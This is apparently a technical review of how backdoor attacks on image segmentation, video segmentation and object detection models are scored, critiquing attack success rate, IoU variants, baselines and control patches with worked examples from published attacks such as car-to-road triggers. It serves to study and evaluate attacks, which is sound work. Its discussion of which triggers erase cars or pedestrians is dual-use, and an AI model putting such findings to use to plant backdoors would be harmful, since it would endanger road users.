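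The same problem affects their conditional attacks, in which the trigger should work only on red cars. The ASR for making the model label cars as people was between 95.23% and 99.21%. To show that the condition works, an evaluator would also have to put the trigger on cars of other colours and measure how often the model mislabels them.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked a version of the Segment Anything Model, which outlines whatever object a user points to. They report an ASR of 90.82% for making the outline disappear and 91.34% for distorting it. Their pixel formula doesn't fit this model, because the model returns an outline without a class. For distortion in particular, an evaluator would have to decide how much the outline must change for the attack to count as a success.

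### What pooling pixels hides

When an evaluator adds up pixels across a test set, large objects dominate the result. Suppose an attacker wants to erase a nearby bus of 50,000 pixels and ten distant pedestrians of 500 pixels each. The ASR is 90.9% (50,000/55,000) if the attack erases only the bus, and 9.1% if it erases only the pedestrians. Counting objects rather than pixels reverses the two scores, since the bus is one object out of 11. For a driving system, missing ten pedestrians could be far worse than missing one bus.

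ASR also doesn't show how the mislabelled pixels are spread across objects. With ten cars of equal size, an ASR of 50% could mean that the model labelled half of every car as road, or that it labelled five cars entirely as road and the other five correctly. A vehicle might still brake for a car that its model had partly recognised, but it would have no reason to brake for one labelled entirely as road.

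A single ASR can also hide differences between classes, as it can for image classifiers. Lan and colleagues used a single backdoor to turn cars, people and sidewalks into road, and reported an overall ASR of 86.37%. When they attacked the classes separately, the rates were 82.33% for cars, 74.75% for people and 93.45% for sidewalks. Sidewalks presumably supply many more pixels than people do, so the overall ASR is a poor measure of how many people disappeared.

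In Zhang and colleagues' separate attacks with road as the target, the ASR was 94.28% for cars, 74.98% for people and about 40% for both riders and motorcycles. If 95% of the victim pixels belonged to cars and 5% to trains, a backdoor with their success rates for cars and trains would have a pooled ASR of 89.6%, although it would almost never work on a train.

A success rate calculated over many pixels can also come from very few images. *ConSeg* reports an ASR of 97.36% with the trigger 230 pixels from its training position, but only two test images were suitable for that test. *ConSeg* acknowledges that the small sample may have inflated the result. The two images contain 131,072 pixels, but pixels of the same object tend to change together, so they amount to far fewer independent trials.

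Scoring each object separately would avoid some of these problems. *ConSeg* instead measures ASR as a proportion of pixels, and Zhang and colleagues count pixels even when they attack a single car. *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025) defines the attacker's goal in terms of objects, for models that combine colour and thermal images. Every pixel of the chosen object should take the target class, and every other object should keep its correct label, including others of the same class.

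That goal is too strict to apply literally as a score, because even good segmentation models mislabel some pixels along the edges of objects. A few such pixels would turn a successful attack into a failure. An evaluator therefore needs a threshold, and the choice can decide the result. In the street image, the model labeled 87.5% of the near car and 25% of the far car as road. If an object counts as erased once 20% of its pixels change, the attack succeeds on both cars. At 50% it succeeds only on the near car, and at 90% on neither. Reporting the share of pixels changed for each object would let readers apply their own threshold.

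## How is overlap measured on the altered output, and how does it compare with success rate?

Pixel ASR counts only pixels in the victim region, so an attack that turns only the cars into road scores no better than one that turns the whole street into road. IoU can distinguish the two attacks because it also falls when an attack changes pixels it should have left alone. But researchers have computed the IoU of the triggered output against several different references.

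The term "perturbation-based IoU" has no agreed definition, so it doesn't identify any one of these comparisons. No paper appears to have established it as the name of a specific metric.

### Three kinds of overlap

As before, f is the trojaned model and T(x) is the image x with the trigger added. For each class c, let P_c be the set of pixels in T(x) that f labels as c.

Target IoU compares this output with the target map, the complete set of labels the attacker wants. If M_c is the set of pixels that have class c in the target map, then:

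target IoU for class c = |P_c ∩ M_c| / |P_c ∪ M_c|

The evaluator usually averages the result over classes. A high target IoU means that the attacker got close to the intended output.

Change IoU compares the pixels whose labels the trigger changed with the victim region, V. If C is the set of pixels where f(T(x)) and f(x) differ, then:

change IoU = |C ∩ V| / |C ∪ V|

A high change IoU means the trigger changed most of the victim region and little else. The new labels don't affect it, so an attack meant to turn cars into road would have a change IoU of 1 if it turned every car into building instead. Counting only the pixels that change to the target class avoids this problem.

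Clean-output IoU compares the model's outputs with and without the trigger. If K_c is the set of pixels that the model labels as c without the trigger, then:

clean-output IoU for class c = |P_c ∩ K_c| / |P_c ∪ K_c|

A low IoU means that the trigger disrupted the prediction, which is success for an attacker who wants any kind of disruption. If the attacker wants only the cars to disappear, the ideal IoU lies between 0 and 1, because the prediction for the rest of the scene should not change.

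The correct labels are a fourth possible reference. *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (2020) compares a model's prediction for a perturbed image with the correct labels, then divides the resulting mIoU by the same model's mIoU on clean images. Dividing makes it easier to compare models that differ in accuracy on clean images. The ratio suits attacks that damage the whole output, but it would barely fall under a selective backdoor. If a model had the same IoU for all 19 classes of a street scene and the backdoor removed only the cars, the ratio would still be about 0.95.

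### Overlap in attacks on untampered models

Work on adversarial inputs already used two of these comparisons in 2019. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, did not modify the models. They searched for small changes to the static parts of a street photograph, such as road and buildings, that would make the model label cars, pedestrians and other moving objects as the nearest background class.

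The paper calculates one mIoU between the altered prediction and the normal prediction (clean-output IoU in this report's terms) and another between the altered prediction and the target map (target IoU). Both cover only the pixels the attack was trying to change. The paper's appendix describes the second score as a comparison between the target map and the normal prediction. That must be a slip, because the score rises steeply as the attack gets stronger, and neither the target map nor the normal prediction depends on the attack's strength.

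The table gives their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes. The step size controls how much the search could alter the image.

| Step size | Clean-output IoU | Target IoU | Pixels with a changed label | Pixels with the target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 15% | 12% |
| 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 100% | 90% |

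In the second row, 98% of the targeted pixels changed label, but only 86% changed to the attack's target label. The clean-output IoU of 0.06 reflects how many pixels changed label but doesn't show how many changed to the target one.

The share of pixels with the target label levels off at 90% because Nakka and Salzmann stopped each search at that rate, so a longer search might have done better. Target IoU levels off much lower, at 0.63, partly because a wrong pixel counts against both its target class and the class it was given. If a target map has two classes of 50 pixels each, and five pixels of each class get the other label, 90% of the pixels are right but each class has an IoU of 45/55, or 0.82. Rare classes probably explain much of the remaining gap, since averaging gives them as much weight as common ones.

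The two measures can also rank results differently. At the largest step size, another network, DRNet, had a higher target IoU than PSPNet (0.67 against 0.63) but a lower success rate (87% against 90%). These gaps are small, and the target maps differed between the networks because Nakka and Salzmann derived them from each network's own normal prediction.

Nakka and Salzmann measured the rest of the image separately and found that its labels stayed the same about 98% of the time or more. The remaining 2% can still be large relative to the victim region. If the victim region fills 10% of an image and all of it changes, a change in 2% of the background adds another 1.8% of the image, and the change IoU is 10/11.8, or 0.85.

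### Attacked mIoU

In *Hidden Backdoor Attack Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced the black-line trigger and an overlap score for triggered images, attacked mean intersection-over-union (mIOU-A). They say that mIOU-A covers all objects in the attacked images, whereas their attack success rate (ASR) covers only objects whose labels the attacker wants to change. They don't say whether mIOU-A compares the output with the true labels or the target labels, but their results make this clear.

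In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the attacker wanted the model to return the same map of a road scene for every triggered image. With a black line as the trigger, DeepLabv3's mIOU-A was 4.0 without a backdoor and 78.5 with one. Scored against the true labels, the model without a backdoor would have done better. Its mIoU on ordinary images was 35.3, and a thin black line should not reduce that to 4.0. The backdoored model would have matched few true labels, because it returned the same road scene for every photograph. mIOU-A is therefore a target IoU, and a high value means that the attack worked.

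Not all later papers use the name mIoU-A this way. *RePAIR* (2026), a defence paper, leaves the victim pixels out of mIoU-A, which makes it the same metric as PBA. A high value there means that the model still segments the rest of the scene well.

Li and colleagues also tried a more selective attack, which turns people into palm trees and leaves everything else alone. They used ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes. One version used the black line as its trigger, and the other used any wall that was already in the picture. These are the results for DeepLabv3:

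| Model | mIOU-A | Pixels matching the target map | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 26.0 | 67.5% | 0% |
| Backdoor, black line | 26.2 | 74.2% | 77.9% |
| Backdoor, wall | 24.3 | 68.0% | 71.9% |

With the black line, the model labeled more than three-quarters of the person pixels as palm tree, but mIOU-A rose by only 0.2 points. Because mIOU-A is an average over 150 classes, even raising the palm tree IoU from 0 to 100 would add only 0.67 points, and small errors in other classes could easily cancel that gain.

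In the wall version, mIOU-A was lower than for the model without a backdoor, although the ASR was 71.9%. The same happened with the other two architectures Li and colleagues tested. The comparison is imperfect because only images with a wall can carry this trigger, so the test images may have differed. Still, a reader who saw only mIOU-A would conclude that these attacks had failed.

The share of pixels that match the target map is more sensitive. It rose by 6.7 points with the black line, the rise one would expect if people covered about 8.6% of the pixels and nothing else changed.

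Overlap and success rate are equal in one of Li and colleagues' attacks, which tries to label every pixel as wall. The target map contains only that class, so the IoU for wall is the share of pixels labelled as wall. They therefore report one number for ASR, mIOU-A and pixel accuracy. Overlap adds no information here because the attack targets every pixel.

### Success rate as recall

The two measures are easiest to relate if we treat the attack as a search for victim pixels. Suppose an attacker wants cars to become road, and the evaluator looks only at pixels that newly become road when the trigger appears. Car pixels that become road are true positives (TP), other pixels that become road are false positives (FP), and car pixels that do not become road are false negatives (FN).

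Recall is the share of victim pixels that the attack changed as intended, TP / (TP + FN). This is the pixel ASR that Lan and colleagues use. Precision is the share of the new road pixels that were cars, TP / (TP + FP), and ASR leaves it out entirely. IoU includes both:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Turning the fraction upside down gives:

1/IoU = (TP + FP)/TP + (TP + FN)/TP − 1 = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

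and therefore:

IoU = 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1)

The relationship simplifies to IoU = ASR / (1 + S/V), where V is the number of victim pixels and S is the number of other pixels the attack also turns into road. For a given ASR, IoU falls as S grows relative to V. IoU can never be higher than ASR, and the two are equal only when S = 0.

ASR exactly equals recall only if the model labels no victim pixels as the target class without the trigger. The difference should be tiny for cars and road, since the clean model mislabels pixels this way at a rate of 0.13%, but it could be larger for sidewalks.

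Consider an image of 10,000 pixels, of which 1,000 are car, 4,000 road and 5,000 other things, treated here as one class. Without the trigger, the model labels everything correctly. The table compares several possible outcomes when the trigger appears:

| Outcome | ASR | Change IoU | Target IoU for road | Clean-output mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0% | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 900 car pixels become road | 90% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
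| 950 car and 950 other pixels become road | 95% | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Every pixel becomes road | 100% | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Only the cars become road, all 1,000 pixels | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For the three imperfect attacks in the middle rows, ASR rises from 90% to 100% while change IoU falls from 0.90 to 0.17, so the two measures rank them in opposite order. The attack that changed 950 car pixels would have beaten the one with 90% ASR on both measures only if it had changed no more than 55 other pixels.

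Target IoU for road is 0.80 even when the trigger does nothing, because 4,000 of the 5,000 pixels that the attacker wants to be road are road already. A reader who didn't know this baseline would think 0.80 was a strong result. The attack that changes 1,900 pixels scores only 0.83, and the one that turns the whole image into road scores lower than no attack. Change IoU starts from zero here because it ignores pixels that were already road.

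The perfect attack has a clean-output mIoU of 0.60. An attack that missed some cars scores 0.64, and one that damaged other parts of the scene scores 0.51. If an evaluator treated the lowest value as the best, the attack that destroyed the entire map would rank first.

Change IoU may not give the right ranking either, because it weighs missed car pixels against pixels wrongly changed outside the car in a fixed way that may not match the attacker's priorities. An attacker who only wants a vehicle to drive into the car ahead might prefer to change 950 car pixels, even if the background changes too. One who hopes to escape notice would probably prefer to change 900 and leave the background unchanged.

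IoU alone is also ambiguous. The attack that spills onto 950 other pixels scores 0.49, but so would an attack that changed 487 car pixels and nothing else. Reporting ASR alongside IoU removes the ambiguity because readers can calculate precision from the two.

### Whether PBA makes overlap unnecessary

Defenders of the usual scores can reply that ASR need not be used alone, since Lan and colleagues and Zhang, Tian and colleagues also report PBA, which covers the non-victim pixels. In the 10,000-pixel example, PBA would be 1.00 when only the 900 car pixels change, 0.81 when 950 other pixels change too, and 0.22 when everything becomes road. Anyone who read both scores would see that the attack had also changed non-victim pixels.

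The reply is sound but incomplete. The pair improves on a single overlap score by separating missed victims from collateral damage, but PBA measures that damage by class. Suppose that the 5,000 other pixels belong to 17 different classes, and that all 950 spilled pixels come from one class of 2,000 pixels. PBA would be 0.96, because the other 16 classes are untouched. If the attack took the same proportion of every class, PBA would be 0.81. The change IoU is 0.49 in both cases.

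The reverse can happen with small classes. If the only spill were 50 pixels, and they made up every traffic light in the picture, PBA would fall to 0.94. That is a worse score than for losing 950 pixels from a single large class. On a real road that might be the right judgement, but a reader could not tell from PBA which loss had happened.

PBA also includes the model's ordinary mistakes, so it needs a clean model's result for comparison. Change IoU largely avoids this problem because it compares the trojaned model's outputs with and without the trigger, and a pixel that was wrong in both counts as unchanged. But it still counts labels that change only because the trigger hides part of the scene, which would also happen in a clean model.

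The reply also fails when a paper omits PBA. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists mean IoU as a measure of performance on clean images and ASR as the measure of attack success. *ConSeg* does the same. It reports mIoU and pixel accuracy for clean images and ASR for the victim pixels, so its main results would not show damage to the rest of a triggered image.

This gap makes some of *ConSeg*'s numbers harder to interpret. When *ConSeg* tested Lan and colleagues' attack on Cityscapes, the ASR was exactly 100% for three of six models. A precise attack could produce that score, but so could a model that labels everything as road. *ConSeg* also describes Li and colleagues' attack as "failing to generate meaningful predictions" in a case where its ASR was 73.7%. It supports that judgement with an example image, and the scores it reports could not have shown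 the problem.

### When the success rate is itself an overlap

For some attacks, what the success rate measures depends on the target. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents BadVSFM, an attack on SAM2, a model that follows an object through a video. The user marks the object with a point, box or mask, and SAM2 outlines it in each frame. When the trigger appears, BadVSFM makes the model return a mask of the attacker's choice.

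In most of their experiments the chosen mask is empty, so that the object disappears. A frame counts as a success if the model returns no object pixels at all, and ASR is the share of such frames. They also tried to make the model return a circle in the middle of the frame, with a radius of 18% of the frame's shorter side. For this target they define ASR as the IoU between the model's mask and the circle, averaged over frames. These are the results on DAVIS, a standard set of videos:

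| How the user marks the object | Empty target: share of frames with an empty mask | Circular target: mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 93.0% | 42.0% |
| Box | 92.2% | 38.0% |
| Mask | 48.3% | 14.7% |

Zhang, Sun and colleagues define both measures, but they report both as ASR in the same table and write that the disappearance target achieves the higher rate. The two rates are not comparable because a single stray pixel makes a frame fail the empty-mask test, while the circle target gives partial credit for overlap in every frame. The circle score reaches 100% only if the model reproduces the circle exactly in all frames. Putting both targets on a common scale would require a different score, because the IoU with an empty target is either zero or undefined.

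An average IoU of 0.42 can also come from very different scores on individual frames. The model might match the target circle exactly in 42% of frames and miss it completely in the rest, or it might return a correctly centered circle with a radius about a third too small in every frame, which also gives an IoU of 0.42. If a frame counted as a success at an IoU of at least 0.5, the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 84%. Publishing the distribution of frame scores, or the success rate at a few thresholds, would narrow this range.

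The two backdoors also affected ordinary videos differently. With point prompts, the clean model had an mIoU of 0.642 on videos without the trigger, averaged over frames. The model with the disappearance backdoor scored 0.556, and the one with the circle backdoor scored 0.506. Zhang, Sun and colleagues call this reasonable, but these drops of 8.6 and 13.6 points on a scale of 100 are much larger than the 0.37-point drop from Lan and colleagues' car-to-road backdoor.

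The paper also reports J&F, a standard video score that averages region overlap with the accuracy of the outline. The printed formula calculates the second half from whole masks, which makes it the Dice coefficient. Dice is never lower than IoU for the same pair of masks, so under that formula J&F could not be lower than mIoU. But J&F is lower throughout the main results, for example 0.526 against 0.642 for the clean model with point prompts. The second half was therefore presumably calculated from outlines, as the name of the score implies.

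For the empty target, Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested a clean model, which returned an empty mask in 2.1% of DAVIS frames with point prompts. It returned none with box or mask prompts, so the 2.1% were probably mistakes caused by the vaguer prompt rather than frames in which the object was out of sight. With this 2.1% as the baseline, the backdoor accounts for about 91 of the disappearance attack's 93 percentage points. A simple BadNets-style attack on SAM2 had an ASR of only 3.5%, and more than half of that would have occurred without a backdoor.

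They give no such clean-model score for the circle, where it could be much higher. In a widescreen frame, the circle covers about 5.7% of the picture. If an ordinary object in the middle of the frame covered 12% of the picture and included the whole circle, a clean model that outlined the object perfectly would have an IoU of 0.48 with the attacker's target. Objects near the edge would score zero, so the average depends on where the objects in the test videos are. Without the clean model's score, we cannot tell how much of the 42.0% comes from the backdoor.

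## Where does overlap mislead on segmentation maps?

Overlap scores have known faults even when nobody has tampered with the model. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) worked with 62 experts in biomedical imaging to compile 37 sources of error, and they expect the same errors in other fields. Some of these errors persist out of habit. In 24% of the 138 competitions they examined, metrics were chosen because they were common practice. A 2018 competition on cell images used the formula for IoU but called it "precision", and influential later papers copied this.

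Backdoors complicate overlap measurement because the reference may be the attacker's target map or the model's normal output. Some remedies from the general literature still work with these references, while others fail or give misleading results. Most examples below use the street scene of 10,000 pixels (1,000 car, 4,000 road and 5,000 other) and an attacker who wants the model to label the cars as road.

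### Pixels that already match the target

A failed attack on this scene still has a target IoU of 0.80 for road, and this baseline rises as the victim gets smaller. If the attack aimed to erase a 50-pixel pedestrian, a trigger that did nothing would score 4,000/4,050, or 0.99.

One remedy is to measure the same score without the trigger and rescale:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

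An attack that turns 900 car pixels into road has a target IoU of 0.98, which becomes 0.90 when rescaled relative to the IoU before the attack. Turning the whole image into road gives a target IoU of 0.50, which rescales to −1.5 because the output is further from the target than before the attack.

Rescaling is fragile when the baseline is close to 1. If the attack erases the whole 50-pixel pedestrian but also turns 50 other pixels into road, its rescaled score is only 0.01. Counting only the pixels that newly become road gives 50/100, or 0.50, which is fairer because half of those pixels belonged to the pedestrian.

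*Adversarial Manhole* (2024) attacks untampered models with a patch on the road. Its success rate counts only pixels under the patch that the model labelled as road before the attack. The same restriction would suit backdoor tests, since an attack can't erase a car that the model never recognised. This restriction would probably have removed most of the trains from Zhang and colleagues' failed train-to-road test, leaving too few pixels for a useful result.

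### Changes to the wrong label

Change IoU doesn't depend on the new label, so turning every car into sky would score 1.0 even if the attacker wanted road. Zhang and colleagues trained backdoors that turned cars into each of 11 background classes, with success rates ranging from 90.58% for wall to 94.28% for road, and 92.50% for sky. If these attacks did similar damage to the rest of the image, their change IoUs would be nearly the same, even though a vehicle would presumably brake for a wall and not for open road.

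Counting only pixels that take the attacker's label fixes this, but the score is 0 both when an attack leaves the cars' labels unchanged and when it changes them all to sidewalk. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by listing the share of victim pixels assigned to each class, which requires no new experiment.

### Empty targets

The target map for this attack contains no cars, so the IoU for the car class is undefined (0/0) if the attack succeeds completely and 0 if the model still labels even one pixel as car.

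Software needs a rule for classes missing from an image's reference map, and the choice of rule can change the results a great deal. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) leaves these classes out of the image's average. An older rule from Csurka and colleagues leaves such a class out only if the prediction lacks it too, and otherwise scores it 0. On ADE20K, where an average image contains about 6% of the classes, the same model had an mIoU of 46.52 under the newer rule and 20.23 under the older one. On Cityscapes, where an average image contains 63% of the classes, the scores were 70.18 and 56.14.

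With three classes (car, road and other), the mean target IoU for the street scene would be:

| Outcome | Newer rule | Older rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 999 of the 1,000 car pixels become road | 0.9999 | 0.67 |
| All 1,000 car pixels become road | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the older rule, a single pixel can lower the score by a third. The newer rule avoids this, but a failed attack scores 0.90 under it. Wang and colleagues prefer the newer rule because predicting a few stray pixels of a nonexistent car matters less than missing a real one. That reasoning doesn't apply to a target map, where the stray car pixels belong to real cars.

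Wang and colleagues give a single object's mask a score of 1 if the reference and prediction are both empty, and 0 if only the reference is empty. When the reference is empty, the average score over video frames is therefore the share of frames in which the predicted mask is empty. BadVSFM scores its disappearance attack this way.

*Metrics reloaded* also recommends special treatment for empty references when combining scores. For an erasure attack, a simpler measure is the share of victim pixels that keep their label, which involves dividing by zero only if there was no victim. If one pixel keeps its label, that would be 0.1% of the car area. An evaluator could count the attack as a success if, say, less than 5% of the victim pixels kept their label.

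### Averages over classes

With 19 classes, each contributes at most 5.3 points of mIoU. A trigger might make an otherwise perfect model label every car in the test set as road. If cars and road appeared in the same proportions as in the street scene, mIoU against the correct labels would lose 5.3 points for the cars and another 1.1 for the road, whose IoU would fall to 0.80.

A loss of 6.3 points is easy to detect, since the standard deviation was only 0.17 points when Wang and colleagues trained the same model three times on Cityscapes. But the average IoU falls by the same amount whether the model misses every car or loses 6.3 points in each of the 19 classes, and the second might do little harm on the road.

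Averaging over attacks can also hide a large drop in overlap against a single attack. *RePAIR* tests its defence against eight attacks and averages the segmentation scores across them. If a defence lowered mIoU by 8 points against one attack and left it unchanged against the other seven, the average would fall by only one point. *RePAIR* also reports the largest deviations above and below each average, which would reveal such a drop.

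The general remedy of reporting IoU for each class works unchanged for backdoors. The most useful classes to report are the victim, the target and whichever other class lost the most IoU.

### Averages over images

Most segmentation papers add up pixels over the whole test set before calculating IoU, although *RankSEG-RMA* (2025) describes a growing preference for scoring each image and averaging the results. Authors may not know which method they used. Reinke and colleagues point out that TorchMetrics, a popular software package, pools all pixels by default when calculating Dice.

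Pooling pixels across images instead of averaging per-image scores can make a large difference to the IoU of a single class. Wang and colleagues compared two models on the trucks in Cityscapes. With pooled pixels, DeepLabV3 had an IoU of 81.48 and UNet had 65.58. With scores averaged over images, they had 53.87 and 53.00. The gap is larger with pooled pixels because UNet struggles with trucks close to the camera, which supply most of the pixels.

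Despite this, the rankings of the 15 models they tested barely changed between the two methods, so the choice of method often matters little for ordinary models. It may matter more for backdoors, since a trigger could work well on near cars and fail on distant ones.

Suppose there are two test images, one with 1,000 car pixels and one with 100. One attack changes every car pixel in the first image and none in the second. A second attack changes 70% of the car pixels in each image. Neither attack changes any other pixels.

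| Attack | Change IoU, pooled | Change IoU, averaged over images |
|---|---|---|
| All of the large car area, none of the small | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 70% of both | 0.70 | 0.70 |

IoU and Dice rank results identically when calculated from the same pixel counts, but *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) warns that their rankings may differ when scores are averaged over images. For example, if one attack has an IoU of 0.5 on each of two images and another has IoUs of 1.0 and 0.05, the second has the higher mean IoU (0.525 against 0.5) but the lower mean Dice (0.55 against 0.67).

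Scores for each image also show where a model does worst, and Wang and colleagues recommend looking at those images. Their DeepLabV3+ model on Cityscapes averaged 70.18 over images, but 17.13 over the worst 5% of images for each class.

Their method needs to be reversed for target IoU, where a high score is bad for the model's user. The lowest 5% of scores would contain only the attacker's failures, while the highest 5% would show the backdoor at its most effective. Zhang and colleagues' main results give only aggregate scores.

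Wang and colleagues also propose scoring each object separately. Their formula has to estimate how to divide wrongly added pixels among objects of the same class. A car-to-road attack removes car pixels and normally adds none, so an evaluator could compare each car's region with and without the trigger exactly. For ordinary models, per-object and per-image scores were close (69.77 and 70.18 for DeepLabV3+), so they suggest that the simpler per-image score is usually enough. It would not be enough for a backdoor meant to erase only one of several cars.

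### Object size and outlines

The same small error lowers IoU far more for a small object than for a large one. If a model places a 10 by 10 pixel object one pixel too low and one pixel too far right, 81 pixels overlap and the IoU is 81/119, or 0.68. For a 100 by 100 pixel object with the same error, the IoU is 9,801/10,199, or 0.96. An attack on distant pedestrians can therefore score lower than one on a nearby bus, even if both attacks follow the outlines equally closely.

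The same effect appears when people outline objects by hand. In *Boundary IoU*, Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021) compared two independent outlines of a fridge and two of a wing. The fridge was more than 100 times larger, but the gap between the two outlines was similar for both objects. The IoU was 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing.

The proposed remedy, Boundary IoU, keeps only the part of each region within a distance d of its own outline and calculates the IoU of the two strips. With strips 5 pixels wide, the large shifted square scores 0.67. The small one still scores 0.68 because the strip covers all of it. The fridge and the wing scored 0.87 and 0.81.

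The distance d should allow for normal disagreement between people's outlines. Cheng and colleagues set it at 2% of the image diagonal for two datasets after checking that pairs of expert outlines had a median score above 0.9. For Cityscapes they suggest 0.5%, or about 6 pixels in an image of 512 by 1,024.

Boundary IoU ignores the interior of large objects, which could be a serious problem for measuring backdoors. Suppose a trigger turns a 100 by 100 pixel car into road except for a rim 5 pixels wide. The pixel success rate is 81%. But if the boundary width d is also 5 pixels, the Boundary IoU between the car's regions with and without the trigger is 1, the same as if the trigger had changed nothing.

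Cheng and colleagues recommend using the lower of Boundary IoU and ordinary IoU, which gives 0.19 for the hollow car. They found that ordinary IoU was lower in only about 0.1% of cases, but they did not test triggered outputs, and a partly successful backdoor might leave rims more often. Using the lower value is cautious only when high overlap means success. If an evaluator uses clean-output IoU and treats low overlap as success, the lower value makes the attack look more successful. For example, the one-pixel shift of the large square would score 0.67 instead of 0.96.

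Overlap is also a poor measure of damage to thin or connected structures. *MS-DKC* (2026) describes this problem in medical images, where a false gap may barely affect the score but make the result much less useful. In a road scene, a trigger might remove a 10-pixel stretch from a guardrail 200 pixels long. The guardrail's IoU with the clean output would still be 0.95, although a vehicle could treat the gap as an opening.

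When an object's centre line matters, *Metrics reloaded* recommends centreline Dice, which measures how well each region covers the other's centre line. It would be about 0.97 here, so it wouldn't show the problem either. Counting connected pieces would work better, because the guardrail has gone from one piece to two.

Boundary scores also depend on the software. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024) warns that faulty code for measuring the distance between outlines can lead to flawed comparisons, and that no single open-source library covers all segmentation metrics. Backdoor researchers have mostly not measured outlines. The main results of Lan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *ConSeg* use only pixel counts and region overlap, so it is unknown whether boundary scores would rank their attacks differently.

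### Changes that any patch would cause

A harmless sticker can change a model's output too. *OmniPatch* (2026) put random patches on Cityscapes images and tested untampered models. PIDNet-S's mIoU fell from 86.95 to 86.51, and four other models lost between 0.03 and 0.92 points.

These losses are small, but even a few changed pixels can distort change IoU when the victim is small. If a harmless patch changes 100 pixels in the street scene, an attack that also changes all 1,000 car pixels would have a change IoU of 0.91. If the victim were a pedestrian of 50 pixels, an attack that changed all 50 as well as the same 100 would have a change IoU of 0.33.

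The remedy is a control patch of the same size in the same place, but without the trigger pattern. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a patch optimised against another model, ICNet, left PIDNet-S with an mIoU of 86.48, while a random patch left it with 86.52. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from having a patch in the picture, though a comparison with only unpatched images might have suggested that the attack transferred slightly between models.

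A control patch needs to match the trigger in both size and position. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) found that as an adversarial patch grew, the output overlapped more with the attacker's target labels. In Zhang and colleagues' car-to-road attack, the success rate was 94.28% with the trigger at the centre of the car, 88.85% at a random place on it and 70.14% outside it, so a control patch on an empty stretch of road would be a poor comparison for a trigger on a car door.

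The test needs both a clean model and a control patch. Comparing the trojaned model with the clean one shows whether the tampering matters, and comparing the trigger with a control patch on the trojaned model shows whether the trigger's pattern matters. Adding the control patch increases the number of runs from four to six, because both models are run on unpatched, control and trigger images.

An evaluator could then count only the pixels that change with the trigger and not with the control patch. But if the control also turns cars into road, subtracting those pixels would hide that the backdoor responds to patterns other than its intended trigger. The control results above all come from untampered models, so they don't show how often backdoors do this.

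Overlap can also be unstable on clean images, which limits its use for detecting backdoors. Zhang and colleagues adapted a detector called TeCo, which corrupts each image in 15 ways and flags images whose mIoU drops unusually far. They tested it on nine attacks using AUC, a measure of how well a detector separates two groups, where 0.5 means guessing. Even at the detector's most sensitive setting, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.61. At the strictest setting, it caught no triggered images. Clean and triggered images had similar scores, so a large drop in overlap under corruption was not a reliable sign of a trigger.

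### Equal areas and unequal harm

Suppose an attack turns all 1,000 car pixels into road and also changes 100 others. Its change IoU is 0.91 whether the extra pixels went from sky to building or from pedestrian to road. Reinke and colleagues list the unequal severity of class confusions as a general problem with common metrics. They give the example of a model that grades a severe illness as mild, which should be penalized far more than a small grading error.

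Giving important pixels more weight, an obvious remedy, can lower the change IoU of a more dangerous attack. If each pedestrian pixel counted ten times, the attack that erased the pedestrians would score 1,000/2,000, or 0.50. The score falls because the extra weight makes the attack's miss of its intended target count for more.

The weights would make sense in a separate measure of harm, such as the number of people missing from the map. *Metrics reloaded* recommends cost-benefit measures when some mistakes are worse than others, but using them for backdoors would require deciding how many mislabeled sky pixels are as bad as one missed pedestrian. Evaluators should decide this before they see the results, because different weights could change which attack ranks first.

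## How do object detectors change the meaning of success and overlap?

An object detector gives each box it returns a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. To tell whether a trigger made a car disappear, an evaluator first has to decide which box, if any, is the car's. Evaluators usually treat two boxes as the same object if their IoU exceeds a threshold, most often 0.5. In this field, they therefore use IoU mainly to decide which boxes count towards ASR, and rarely as the score itself.

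Suppose a car's true box is 100 by 100 pixels. With the trigger present, the model returns a car box of the same size, 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The car counts as detected at a threshold of 0.5 but as missing at 0.75, even though the model still predicts a car in nearly the right place. A stricter threshold therefore raises the ASR of an attack meant to make objects disappear.

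The IoU threshold has the opposite effect when success requires a match. If the attacker wants the car labelled as a person, and the shifted box has that label, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.75.

A threshold also hides attacks that only move boxes, one of the four kinds that Reese and colleagues list. A box 100 pixels wide can slide 33 pixels sideways before its IoU with the original falls to 0.5. IoU would be a better score than a success rate for these attacks because it shows how far the box has moved.

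### Success conditions for each goal

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced backdoor attacks on detectors and defined an ASR for each of the attacker's goals. A box counts only if its confidence and IoU are both above 0.5.

- If objects should disappear, ASR is the number of boxes of the chosen class that vanish, divided by the number of labelled objects of that class.
- If objects should change class, it is the number of boxes that switch to the attacker's class because of the trigger, divided by the number of labelled objects of other classes.
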